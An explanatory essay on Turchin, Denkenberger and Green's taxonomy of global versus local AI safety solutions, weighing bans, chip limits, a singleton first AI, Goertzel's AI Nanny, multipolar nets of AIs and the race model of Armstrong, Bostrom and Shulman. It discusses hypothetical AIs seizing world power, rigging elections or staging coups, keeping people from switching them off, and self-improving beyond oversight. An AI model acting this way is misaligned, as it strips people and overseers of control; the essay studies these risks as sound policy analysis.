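# Global and local solutions to AI safety: the taxonomy of Turchin, Denkenberger and Green

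## The difference between local and global solutions

Research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) deals mostly with single systems. Some researchers work on alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Others work on confinement, or "boxing", which means running an AI in a closed environment from which it cannot act on the outside world. Even if one laboratory makes its own system completely safe, a rival that does not know the method, or has no time for it, can still build a dangerous AI. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) based a new classification of safety proposals on this problem of "other AIs" in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*.

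Alexey Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, wrote the draft. David Denkenberger, of the University of Alaska Fairbanks and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, and Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, reviewed and edited it. The journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* published the paper on 20 February 2019. In the paper, "AI" means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across most mental tasks, and superintelligence, which far exceeds any human in nearly every field. Both would be distant descendants of the machine-learning systems of the time. The paper does not cover the safety of narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

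### Definitions and transfer mechanisms

In their introduction, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green define a local solution as one that affects only one AI, such as alignment, AI ethics or boxing. A global solution affects any potential AI in the world. Their examples are a worldwide renunciation of AI and the use of the first superintelligence to stop anybody from building a second. The abstract defines global solutions more strongly, as those that "ensure any AI on Earth is not dangerous".

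What counts as a global solution depends on whether it must "affect" every potential AI, as in the introduction's definition, or "ensure" safety, as in the abstract's. An "AI winter", a collapse of interest in the field, meets only the first definition. The authors list it among the ways of slowing AI down. It would affect every potential AI by shrinking budgets at laboratories everywhere, but it would not ensure safety, since the surviving laboratories could build the same systems some years later with no better idea of how to make them safe. The same is true of much of the authors' catalogue. The stricter definition also rules out a global solution that fails, which would leave little point in asking how risky each one is, as the authors do at length. The workable reading, between these two, is that a global solution is a measure *meant* to keep any AI anywhere on Earth from being dangerous,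 whether or not it would succeed.

Local work can still be useful, but Turchin and colleagues claim that a local solution needs something to carry it to the rest of the world. They call this an external transfer mechanism and name two.

The first is an international agreement. Researchers find a method that makes an AI safe, governments agree to require it, and inspectors check that developers comply. The weakness of this approach is that every developer has to comply. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, warn that if even one nation refuses, the result might be catastrophe. They also report arguments that AGI is harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme because it needs much less infrastructure.

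The second way a local solution can become global is for the first AI built on it to become a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top level. If the first superintelligence is safe and prevents the creation of all others, the world is protected from unsafe superintelligence without a treaty. The drawback is that one AI, or whoever directs it, holds power over everybody else.

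In practice the two mechanisms may overlap. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a suggestion by Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, that machine intelligences could serve as treaty inspectors and report only violations, which would protect state secrets. A regime that could enforce its rules this way would be a kind of singleton created by treaty.

Some local solutions also spread badly. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a boxed AI is less useful to its owner than a free one, which makes it less likely that everyone will box theirs. They make a similar point about an Oracle AI, which only answers questions. Trading algorithms already act within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each decision, so a firm that kept its AI as a pure adviser would lose to one that let it trade. Because owners can turn an oracle into a free agent fairly easily, and many will have reason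 to, Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that oracles are not a solution by themselves, even if each oracle is safer than the alternative. Such cases motivate the main thesis of Turchin and colleagues that not every local solution scales to the whole world, or does so ethically and safely, and that anyone choosing a local method should ask in advance how it would spread.

### Two earlier schemes

Turchin and colleagues (2019) cite the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy as one of two forerunners. The survey sorts proposals by where the safeguard is. Societal proposals change laws, research policy or people themselves. External constraints restrict an AI from outside, as boxing does, and internal constraints are part of its design. Turchin and colleagues regard most of these proposals as local.

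The two schemes group solutions differently. Sotala and Yampolskiy place a community of AGIs that police one another among the external constraints, alongside boxing. Under the newer scheme, boxing is local because it contains one AI, while mutual policing is global because it covers every AI. The underlying worry was not new in 2019. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already called it a "frequently forgotten point" that it is "not enough to ensure that only some AGIs are safe", and had asked that any proposal include a mechanism covering most or nearly all of them. Turchin and colleagues made this requirement the main division of the field.

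The other forerunner, Dewey (2015), gives the clearest argument for doing so. *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* considers a world in which every AI project carries some risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. (A fast takeoff is a rise of AI from about human level to far above it that leaves little time to react.) Dewey observes that the chance of survival in such a world decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk.

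If each project independently carries a risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative risk of 1 per cent, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred projects. If half of all projects adopt a perfect local solution, only fifty of the hundred remain dangerous, and the chance of survival rises to about 60 per cent. After two hundred projects, it is back to 37 per cent. The local solution delays the decline, but the chance of survival still approaches zero as projects accumulate. The decline stops only if every project adopts the solution, which is the aim of a treaty, or if new dangerous projects cease, which a ban or a singleton would bring about.

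Dewey finds four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk:

- international coordination;
- a sovereign AI, meaning a superintelligence that acts independently on a global scale;
- an AI-empowered project, in which people use AI to gain the necessary power;
- some other decisive technological advantage.

Dewey thinks any of his four strategies must allow for government involvement and for the many projects that will be unable or unwilling to pay for robust control of their systems. Three of the four concentrate power in a single holder, perhaps because he is concerned with fast takeoff. Turchin and colleagues also consider slow takeoffs, and they arrange their global solutions by the number of AI systems that people eventually create. This lets them include preventing AI and using one AI to prevent others, as well as solutions that have no obvious place among Dewey's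 four, such as many AIs in balance or humans as part of AI.

### Levels of safety and the paper's assumptions

"Not dangerous" needs a standard, and the authors offer five levels of outcome, which they rank by human well-being.

| Level | Outcome | Acceptable to the authors? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Last man" | At least one human survives, perhaps in a "zoo" or as an upload (a working copy of a human mind run on a computer) | No |
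| 2. "AI survivors" | A group survives and may partly rebuild civilisation, for example because the AI halts or leaves Earth | No |
| 3. "No AI" | No AI catastrophe occurs, because a ban holds or the technology never reaches AGI | Yes |
| 4. "Better now" | Civilisation continues almost as it is, with benefits such as cures for diseases and slower ageing, probably under a powerful but limited guardian AI | Yes |
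| 5. "Infinite good" | A superintelligence maximises human values to a degree that people today cannot imagine | Yes |

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green reject the first two levels because both involve unimaginable suffering and a risk of extinction, so survival alone does not count as safety. They accept the third level, a world without advanced AI, yet later in the paper they reject preventing AI as a policy. This shows that the scale grades outcomes and not the means of reaching them. The scale also measures only how humans fare, so an AI that treated people well and other minds terribly could still reach level 4.

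Turchin, Denkenberger and Green assume that AI above human level is possible in the twenty-first century, and that the world's social and political structure will be "approximately the same as now" when it arrives. The second assumption implies rival states, competing companies and no world government, so it underlies many of their judgements about which global solutions are feasible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt it in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he argues that people who dismiss international restraint often anchor too much on current politics and forget how far advanced AI may change both political will and the available tools. If he is right, some proposals that looked hopeless in 2019 deserve a second assessment.

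### Christiano's objection

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the argument that most threatens the paper's central claim. He calls an AI *efficient* if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other system people could build with available technology. It is *safe* if it applies its efforts as its users would want, so that they keep effective control over most of the money and influence it acquires. He argues that if AI can be both, the most serious concerns about AI risk disappear, however badly society coordinates.

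The economic reasoning is that when unsafe systems are more productive, resources invested in them compound faster, and humanity's share of influence shrinks every year. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investment by 30 to 1,000 in a decade, so even a tiny group of defectors would soon matter. A small advantage has much less effect. If ordinary investments returned 4 per cent a year, for example, a system with a tenth more return would earn 4.4 per cent, and its owner would gain only about 4 per cent on everyone else in ten years. With no advantage, there is no economic reason for the unsafe share to grow.

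On this account, a good enough local solution needs neither a treaty nor a singleton, because developers would adopt it out of self-interest. Turchin and colleagues come close to agreeing. They write that any reasonable developer would be drawn to a proven method for aligning an arbitrary AI, because it would keep the developer safe and let them set the AI's goals.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green reply that the developer could still align the AI with a "dangerous, egoistic goal". Christiano defines safety relative to the user, so an AI that faithfully helps its user commit mass murder counts as safe. However good the technical solution is, there will still be malicious builders, and some who are merely careless or eccentric. Christiano's list of reasons for choosing an unsafe system includes the pursuit of higher returns, sympathy with the system's own goals, and a wish to see intelligence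 expand for its own sake. Only the first of these would disappear if safe systems were equally efficient. A developer may also never learn of the method, or may implement it badly.

How much these people matter depends on whether a small group with AI could cause a catastrophe before others stop it, which neither side settles. In Christiano's model, harm is roughly proportional to resources. A malicious group with a thousandth of the world's AI has about a thousandth of the influence, and faces 999 equally capable parts that serve their own users. In Dewey's model, a single bad project can cause an existential catastrophe. If a small AI could design a virus that kills most people before anyone can respond, equal efficiency gives little protection and the paper's claim stands. If defenders can contain such attacks, a widely adopted local solution may be most of what the world needs.

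Christiano does not expect safe AI to be quite as efficient as unsafe AI, and describes technical and social progress as partial substitutes. Christiano thinks society has a good chance of coping if safe systems are 10 per cent less efficient, but would probably fail if they were ten times less efficient. This is more useful than the distinction between local and global solutions alone, because it relates the two. The less efficiency individual developers lose by making their systems safe, the less coercion is needed to make safety universal. Christiano adds that in a very fast takeoff, the first developer might take over the world even with a safe system ten times less efficient than the alternative, in ten weeks instead of one, provided that no competitor was close behind. This is the singleton mechanism again, and Christiano thinks the situation is unlikely.

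### Carlsmith's account

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) addresses both parts of this problem. It describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation tracks both the frontier and the range, and capability restraint holds development back when the frontier would otherwise leave the range. The problem of other AIs arises once there is more than one developer, because one may be cautious while another is not, and each may take greater risks for fear that the other will gain power.

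Both safety progress and capability restraint, in Carlsmith's terms, can be local or global. Safety progress includes "hardening" the world against rogue AI, which protects people even from systems that nobody has aligned. Restraint can be local, since the later essay distinguishes individual restraint, such as a leading company spending its lead on safety work, from collective restraint. A developer can exercise individual restraint without anyone's permission, but only while its lead lasts, and if it drops out of the race altogether, the remaining developers continue to pose the risk. The local/global distinction therefore has to be applied to each proposal separately.

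Carlsmith also gives a reason not to insist on the word "ensure". Someone who plans for the worst case, in which anybody could turn an old phone into a superintelligence able to take over the world, may end up favouring highly coercive and centralised global governance, which has many dangers of its own. National governments can regulate companies within their borders, but no equivalent body regulates states. Carlsmith doubts that creating one, with a worldwide monopoly on force, would be desirable even if it greatly reduced the risk from misaligned AI.

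## Preventing AI, or using one AI to prevent others

The most direct way to prevent dangerous AI anywhere on Earth is to ensure that nobody builds AI at all. Turchin and colleagues call such solutions "No AI". Their second group, "One AI", is based on the expectation that somebody will build a first powerful system, and relies on that system or its owners to prevent all others. Both groups require somebody who can stop an AI project in any country, and most of the objections concern who that would be.

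### Bans and the power to enforce them

In 2019, Turchin and colleagues wrote that few people argued for a global ban on AI. They considered a ban unfeasible at the time and likely to help only bad actors. A law might forbid self-improving systems, but in a divided world only a powerful global government could enforce it everywhere. The closest alternative they describe is for the most developed countries to adopt a ban and then impose it on smaller states through a military coalition, as in the 2003 Iraq war.

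Turchin, Denkenberger and Green also consider a United Nations agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety rules for its members, inspects their facilities and in exchange gives them access to recent results. When the IAEA fails, other states resort to sanctions, as against Iran and North Korea, or to war, as in Iraq. An AI agency would need much tighter and swifter control, presumably because a dangerous AI could escape control before sanctions took effect. It would also need the power to use force, including cyberweapons and possibly nuclear weapons. They conclude that it would be "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". They expect theoretical arguments alone to win little or no support for such a body. They think only a spectacular accident might change that, such as an AI-based virus that hacked hundreds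 of aeroplanes and crashed them into nuclear power plants.

Support for a ban has grown without a disaster of that kind. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, a US senator, and Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. The definition of superintelligence in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which most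 researchers would call AGI. Read literally, the ban could cover a product that people already use, because on the day the bill was announced OpenAI released a model that its president thought might already qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. After the November midterm elections, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium. He suggested that the Congress that meets in 2027 may debate how to pause AI rather than whether to.

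Any treaty needs the consent of the United States government, which is opposed. When Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for safeguards in September, the White House science adviser replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it through a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Altman had already revived the comparison with the IAEA in July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises a version in which a US-led forum would certify countries and companies, and those that refused would lose access to leading models and markets. This avoids force, but it gives the least leverage over a country that builds its own leading models.

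*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a conditional treaty, which would allow advanced AI as long as developers pass certain audits. The treaty would apply to any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Government safety institutes would examine these models during development, and the state concerned would have to pause any project whose risk they judged unacceptable. The review also shows two weaknesses. The thresholds in existing proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand, and no current test can certify that a system is safe, so the institutes would have to decide on incomplete evidence.

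A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. According to Turchin and colleagues, MIRI planned in the 2000s to create the first safe superintelligence itself, so it has in effect moved from the "One AI" group to the "No AI" group.

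Neither treaty formally sets up a world government. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to the states that sign. Scher and colleagues rely on national intelligence services, export controls and sanctions, under a council led by the United States and China. But the coalition in this second treaty could also use whatever means its members have to disrupt projects in countries that never joined. The United States and China would then decide what everyone else may build, which comes close to the single-purpose world government that the 2019 paper predicted.

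### Limits on chips and other inputs

A ban is easier to enforce if AI requires something scarce. Turchin and colleagues listed supercomputers, programmers, knowledge, internet access, electricity and chip factories, and regarded the factories as the rarest. They counted around 200 worldwide, each costing billions of dollars. Closing the factories would end the supply of new computers, but Turchin and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, since existing graphics cards might suffice to create AI. They also expected the closures to cause significant economic damage.

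Krueger and colleagues have proposed a "hardwired pause" that addresses both problems. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models, so people could keep using the AI they have. The team estimates that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of the older chips. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. If the world had ten million chips, for example, 0.1 per cent would be ten thousand, and leading AI projects need thousands. The danger would then depend largely on whether one owner could collect them.

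Better algorithms also weaken any limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, the upper limit in their draft treaty, would take less than 10²² in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100) and fall in the range that nobody monitors. They would therefore restrict research as well. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing a 2026 paper on verification, says that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run too small for governments to catch.

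Knowledge is probably the hardest input to control. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, a commentary by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, is more sceptical. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company noted that people could already reproduce the vulnerability in question on rival systems.

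National governments do limit inputs to AI development, though for other purposes. US export controls, for example, require companies to get a licence before selling advanced AI chips to China. The controls may slow Chinese developers but don't restrict American ones, so they affect who builds a dangerous AI more than whether one is built.

Delay is the weakest form of prevention in the 2019 paper. Public fear, heavy regulation or researchers leaving the field might slow AI research, but the 2008 recession had no measurable effect on it. Turchin and colleagues also list destructive means, such as nuclear strikes on research centres, and reject them as impractical and morally unacceptable.

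### Why the authors reject prevention

Turchin and colleagues rate a world without advanced AI as acceptable on their scale of safety, but they conclude that a "no AI" solution clearly "should not be implemented". They consider it unethical because people would lose the benefits of AI, and ineffective because the pressure to build AI is intense.

The two reasons against a ban, that it would fail and that it would forfeit AI's benefits, are hard to combine, because a ban that failed would forfeit few benefits. Both apply in full only where law-abiding countries obey the ban and others ignore it. The loss also depends on how long the ban lasts. Scher and colleagues would keep existing applications and lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had years of success, although they accept that this could take decades. People who died before then would never get the benefits, though later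 generations would.

The argument from pressure has more support. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that armed forces want the same capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a moratorium, and they expect states to break any treaty that lacks verification and the threat of force. One possible answer is to place American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with access to work logs and internal messages. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that such low-tech methods would be enough if governments wanted a slowdown.

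Some of the people under this pressure want help resisting it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. It is therefore still reasonable to think a ban would be ineffective, but this depends on politics that can change, so it is not a permanent reason to rule out prevention.

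### The first AI as a world power

In the "One AI" group, the first AI becomes a singleton, and Turchin and colleagues describe several ways it could gain the necessary power. A superpower might build it in secret and combine it with its existing intelligence services and nuclear weapons. Even a narrow AI that calculates nuclear war scenarios might show such a state how to strike with little risk of retaliation. The AI does not need to improve itself if it is good enough at designing weapons or planning strategy.

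An AI might also gain power peacefully. If it had superhuman skill at finding agreements that benefit all sides, it could offer this as a service, and countries might unite because they prefer its settlements to conflict. Commercial success is a less reassuring route, because in a scenario by the physicist Max Tegmark that the paper cites, the first AI earns a fortune and then consolidates its power by rigging elections or staging coups.

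Turchin, Denkenberger and Green consider making a safe first AI more likely by gathering the best researchers in something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Its scientists studied in advance whether an explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later nuclear programmes took less care. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian workers dropped explosives while assembling their country's first device. If AI follows this pattern, the first concerted effort may be more careful than later ones. A project that was years ahead would also have a "safety time gap", extra time to work on safety before a competitor caught up.

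Three nuclear programmes are weak evidence for a general rule. The lead may also be much shorter than the authors hoped. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Why a plan to stop all other AIs invites attack

The authors' main objection to this group concerns what rivals would do before the AI is finished. Their argument runs as follows:

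1. Safety researchers often assume that the first superintelligence will prevent all others.
2. Suppose that it appears in the United States. It must then stop any similar project in China.
3. Under international law, this could be an act of war.
4. A government that deliberately builds such an AI is therefore preparing to start a war as soon as the system works.
5. Rivals that learn of the plan have a reason to attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons.
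6. If nobody attacks in time, the AI will need military power to stop other projects and to keep people from switching it off. Other advanced AIs will resist, and humanity could perish or become a hostage in the war between them.

Turchin and colleagues compare the plan to a doomsday bomb, which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought could be more provocative to build than a nuclear attack. The intention alone might attract foreign secret services. They add that anyone who publicly advises AI developers to take over the world may face legal consequences, which could keep a safety theory that includes this advice from spreading. They call the solution "intrinsically risky". Rivals might attack even a well-aligned AI, because their decision depends on what they believe about it, and they have little reason to trust its makers.

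Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same expectation but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that no great power will let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence or lose control of one, and that each can sabotage the other's projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks escalate from espionage and covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. Since every government can expect its bid for dominance to fail, none should attempt one. Satellites could easily observe an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, they argue, and China would not wait for the United States to finish it. They see the reaction that makes "One AI" dangerous in the 2019 paper as a way to postpone superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations.

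Whether this is stable depends largely on the weapon. Turchin and colleagues have a nuclear strike in mind, while Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten only ballistic attacks, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the risk by reaching formal understandings not to fortify data centres, building them far from cities, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, but these measures require much of the cooperation that deterrence is supposed to replace.

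### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, proposed a single AI with a more limited task. His "AI Nanny" would keep the world under control while people work out how to create superintelligence safely. It would have four properties:

- general intelligence somewhat above the human level;
- connections to powerful surveillance systems around the world;
- control of a massive force of robots;
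- a design with an explicit set of goals.

Turchin and colleagues distinguish four levels at which people could carry out the idea. The lowest is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own, which enforces a ban on self-improving systems. At the second level, a large international project builds an AI that relies more on extensive data and models than on flexible reasoning. A human upload could also do this job as an "AI king", which they admit would be controversial. The third level is AI police, a network of narrow AIs that watch for dangerous ones. The fourth is a superintelligence as far above humans as humans are above apes. They attribute this version to Goertzel, although the properties they quote from him include intelligence only "somewhat above the human level". The lowest level is hard to tell apart from a well-enforced ban, so the taxonomy barely separates "No AI"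 from "One AI" there.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk, objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. With worldwide surveillance and a robot force, a Nanny that misunderstood its goals would be as dangerous as the systems it was meant to stop. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green agree that this is true of the fourth level, but reply that a weaker system might be able to control research while remaining under human control. It could store a large database of ready-made solutions and consist of many opaque neural networks, which would prevent it from improving itself. Its enormous size would keep it from leaking onto the internet.

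This reply is less convincing now than when it was made. A system need not understand or edit its own network to produce a better one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which thousands of copies of an AI do research and together design the next generation, which they could do even if their networks were opaque. They also treat the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, as a serious risk, so a network's size gives limited protection. Opacity also makes oversight harder, because people cannot easily check the goals of a system they cannot read. A Nanny of limited ability may still be safer than a superintelligence, but people would have to keep it limited by controlling what it does and who trains its successor.

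Even a safe AI Nanny would need power over the whole world. It could seize that power, with the risks of pre-emptive attack, or most countries could join peacefully and force the remaining "rogue states" to comply. Turchin and colleagues therefore think that a united world government may have to come first, and suggest two ways it could arise. One country might gain an overwhelming military advantage from something other than advanced AI, such as nanotechnological weapons or narrow-AI robotics. Or the risks of AI might become so visible that most countries give up their sovereignty to the United Nations, for example after an AI-based virus devastates infrastructure or a first self-improving AI fails spectacularly.

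A world government able to install an AI Nanny could probably enforce a ban on AI without one, at least while building AI takes large, visible facilities. The Nanny would be most useful later, when dangerous projects had become too small and numerous for human inspectors to monitor.

### A "CERN for AI"

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green's most concrete route to a Nanny is an international laboratory. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had suggested an AI counterpart to CERN, the European centre for nuclear research, which they compare with the Baruch Plan of 1946 to centralise nuclear research. Countries have already shared very large projects such as the Human Genome Project. But Turchin and colleagues feared that the opportunity might have passed, because many large companies had their own projects, and hardware and published research were widely available.

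Later proposals pair the laboratory with a ban on advanced AI development by everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues describe a "Multinational AGI Consortium", which alone could develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory", which would take over development at 10²³ FLOP and stop at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their own treaty does not exempt such a laboratory. This seems wise, since an exemption would free the most powerful models from the audits that everyone else must pass.

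Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2025 that policymakers had shown less interest in a CERN for AI than in a national Manhattan Project. The leading proposals of 2026 would set rules for separate projects. At the G7 summit in June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led coalition to shape international standards, and Altman asked for an international testing forum, but governments made no binding commitments, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. China is meanwhile building up the World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. With the two leading AI powers organising separately, a joint laboratory looks less likely than it did when Marcus suggested it.

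## Many AIs in balance, and humans as part of AI

"No AI" and "One AI" solutions keep the number of powerful AIs at zero or one. The third group, "Many AI", assumes that different teams will build many such systems, and relies on the systems to restrain one another in what Turchin and colleagues call a net of AIs. They name Elon Musk as its most prominent backer, because he wanted to connect AI teams through openness and to upgrade humans so that they would not become obsolete. Upgrading humans belongs to the fourth group, in which people become part of the AI.

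### How a net would protect people

Many AIs together are more intelligent than a single rogue AI, one that pursues its own growth or goals outside anyone's control. They could therefore set up AI police to stop it, much as the immune system stops a cancerous cell from multiplying. The police would need enough transparency everywhere to prevent any AI from growing in secret.

Variety in the AIs' goals offers a different kind of protection. If the world's only superintelligence has a badly specified goal, nobody may be able to correct the mistake, whereas many AIs with different goals will probably include some whose goals are good for people. Turchin and colleagues concede that other AIs may have harmful goals, so variety helps only if the benevolent AIs have enough power to protect humans from the rest.

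They call the stable version of this arrangement a "Multipolar Singleton". The phrase sounds contradictory, but a singleton needs only one decision-making process at the top, and here that process would be constant negotiation and trade among the AIs. They list five necessary conditions:

- Many superhuman AIs exist.
- All of them benefit from cooperation and have some way to settle conflicts peacefully.
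- Their final goals differ, and some are better for humans than others.
- Space is large enough for AIs with vast ambitions to expand in different directions without fighting.
- The AIs find it worthwhile to run AI police against unlimited self-improvement and other dangers.

These conditions describe a net that already works, since peaceful settlement and effective policing are most of what anyone would want from one. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green leave open how to reach such a net, and whether it would last, collapse into war or end in the dictatorship of a single AI.

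They also distinguish four rough sizes:

| Number of AIs | Comparison | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| Two | The Cold War, and only semi-stable | A tight arms race |
| Several to dozens | Nation-states | States or large companies |
| Thousands to billions | Human society | Uploads, or augmented or genetically modified people, none far above human level |
| Uncountably many | A network of connected devices with AIs as nodes | The "AI-medium", an intelligence that arises from many interacting parts |

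The protection from superior intelligence depends heavily on the number of AIs. Among ten equally capable AIs, nine can act against one rogue. If there are only two, the rogue is as strong as its opponent, and little except the threat of mutual destruction deters it.

### Openness between teams

To get many AIs of similar ability, Turchin and colleagues imagine an "open net" of teams that freely exchange ideas, datasets and results. No member could gain a decisive lead, so several would approach self-improving AI at about the same time. Teams outside the net would lack its members' knowledge, and the members could buy up hardware and make the easiest improvements before a rogue did. A team that stopped publishing would also alert the others, as German scientists hinted at a bomb project when they stopped publishing on uranium in 1939. Turchin and colleagues admit that some teams could use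 what others share and keep their own results secret.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green cite Bostrom for the objection that openness could speed up dangerous research. But in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considers that effect relatively weak and worries more that openness would make the race closer. Suppose that a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead could take the time and still finish first, while one with a month's lead would be overtaken by somebody less careful. A safety method that made the AI a hundred times slower would cause the same problem.

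Turchin and colleagues also raise the objection that one AI might kill everybody before the others could react, for example with a biological virus or a very large cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon with long-lasting fallout. They answer that many AIs could probably watch one another closely enough to prevent this or contain the damage. Bostrom has a version that is harder to answer, in which attack becomes much cheaper than defence at some level of technology. For example, a microorganism may be inexpensive to engineer but prohibitively expensive to guard against. The greater total intelligence of the net would then help little, and every additional independent actor would make a release more likely.

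Bostrom also doubts that having many AIs protects people. Competition among modern humans did little to protect other hominid species, and AIs might likewise balance one another and still push people aside. Openness may also reduce the variety the net depends on, because laboratories that share code are likely to build similar systems with the same flaw.

If several AIs are safer than one, he suggests, it might be better for a single developer to build them all and keep their abilities in balance, though they might then fail in similar ways. Turchin and colleagues consider a similar plan, but only as a backup for a team that has lost control of its first AI. They compare it with "beneficial" computer viruses, an idea that researchers rejected because a virus sent to disable another would spread less and do harm of its own.

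Bostrom favours sharing safety techniques and goals, but is more cautious about sharing code and scientific results. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a comparable compromise, in which developers use a risk assessment to decide how openly to release a model. It finds, however, that developers have no common standard for these decisions.

### The race model

The 2019 paper takes its main evidence on the number of teams from a mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams that compete to build the first AI under these rules:

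- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from the range 0 to *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost a team some of its chance.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

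A high *µ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. It loses *ε*/*n*, because it bears the extra risk *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

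With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, safety falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. The formulas for the other cases give these risks, again at full enmity:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 10 | Five teams, *µ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
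| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

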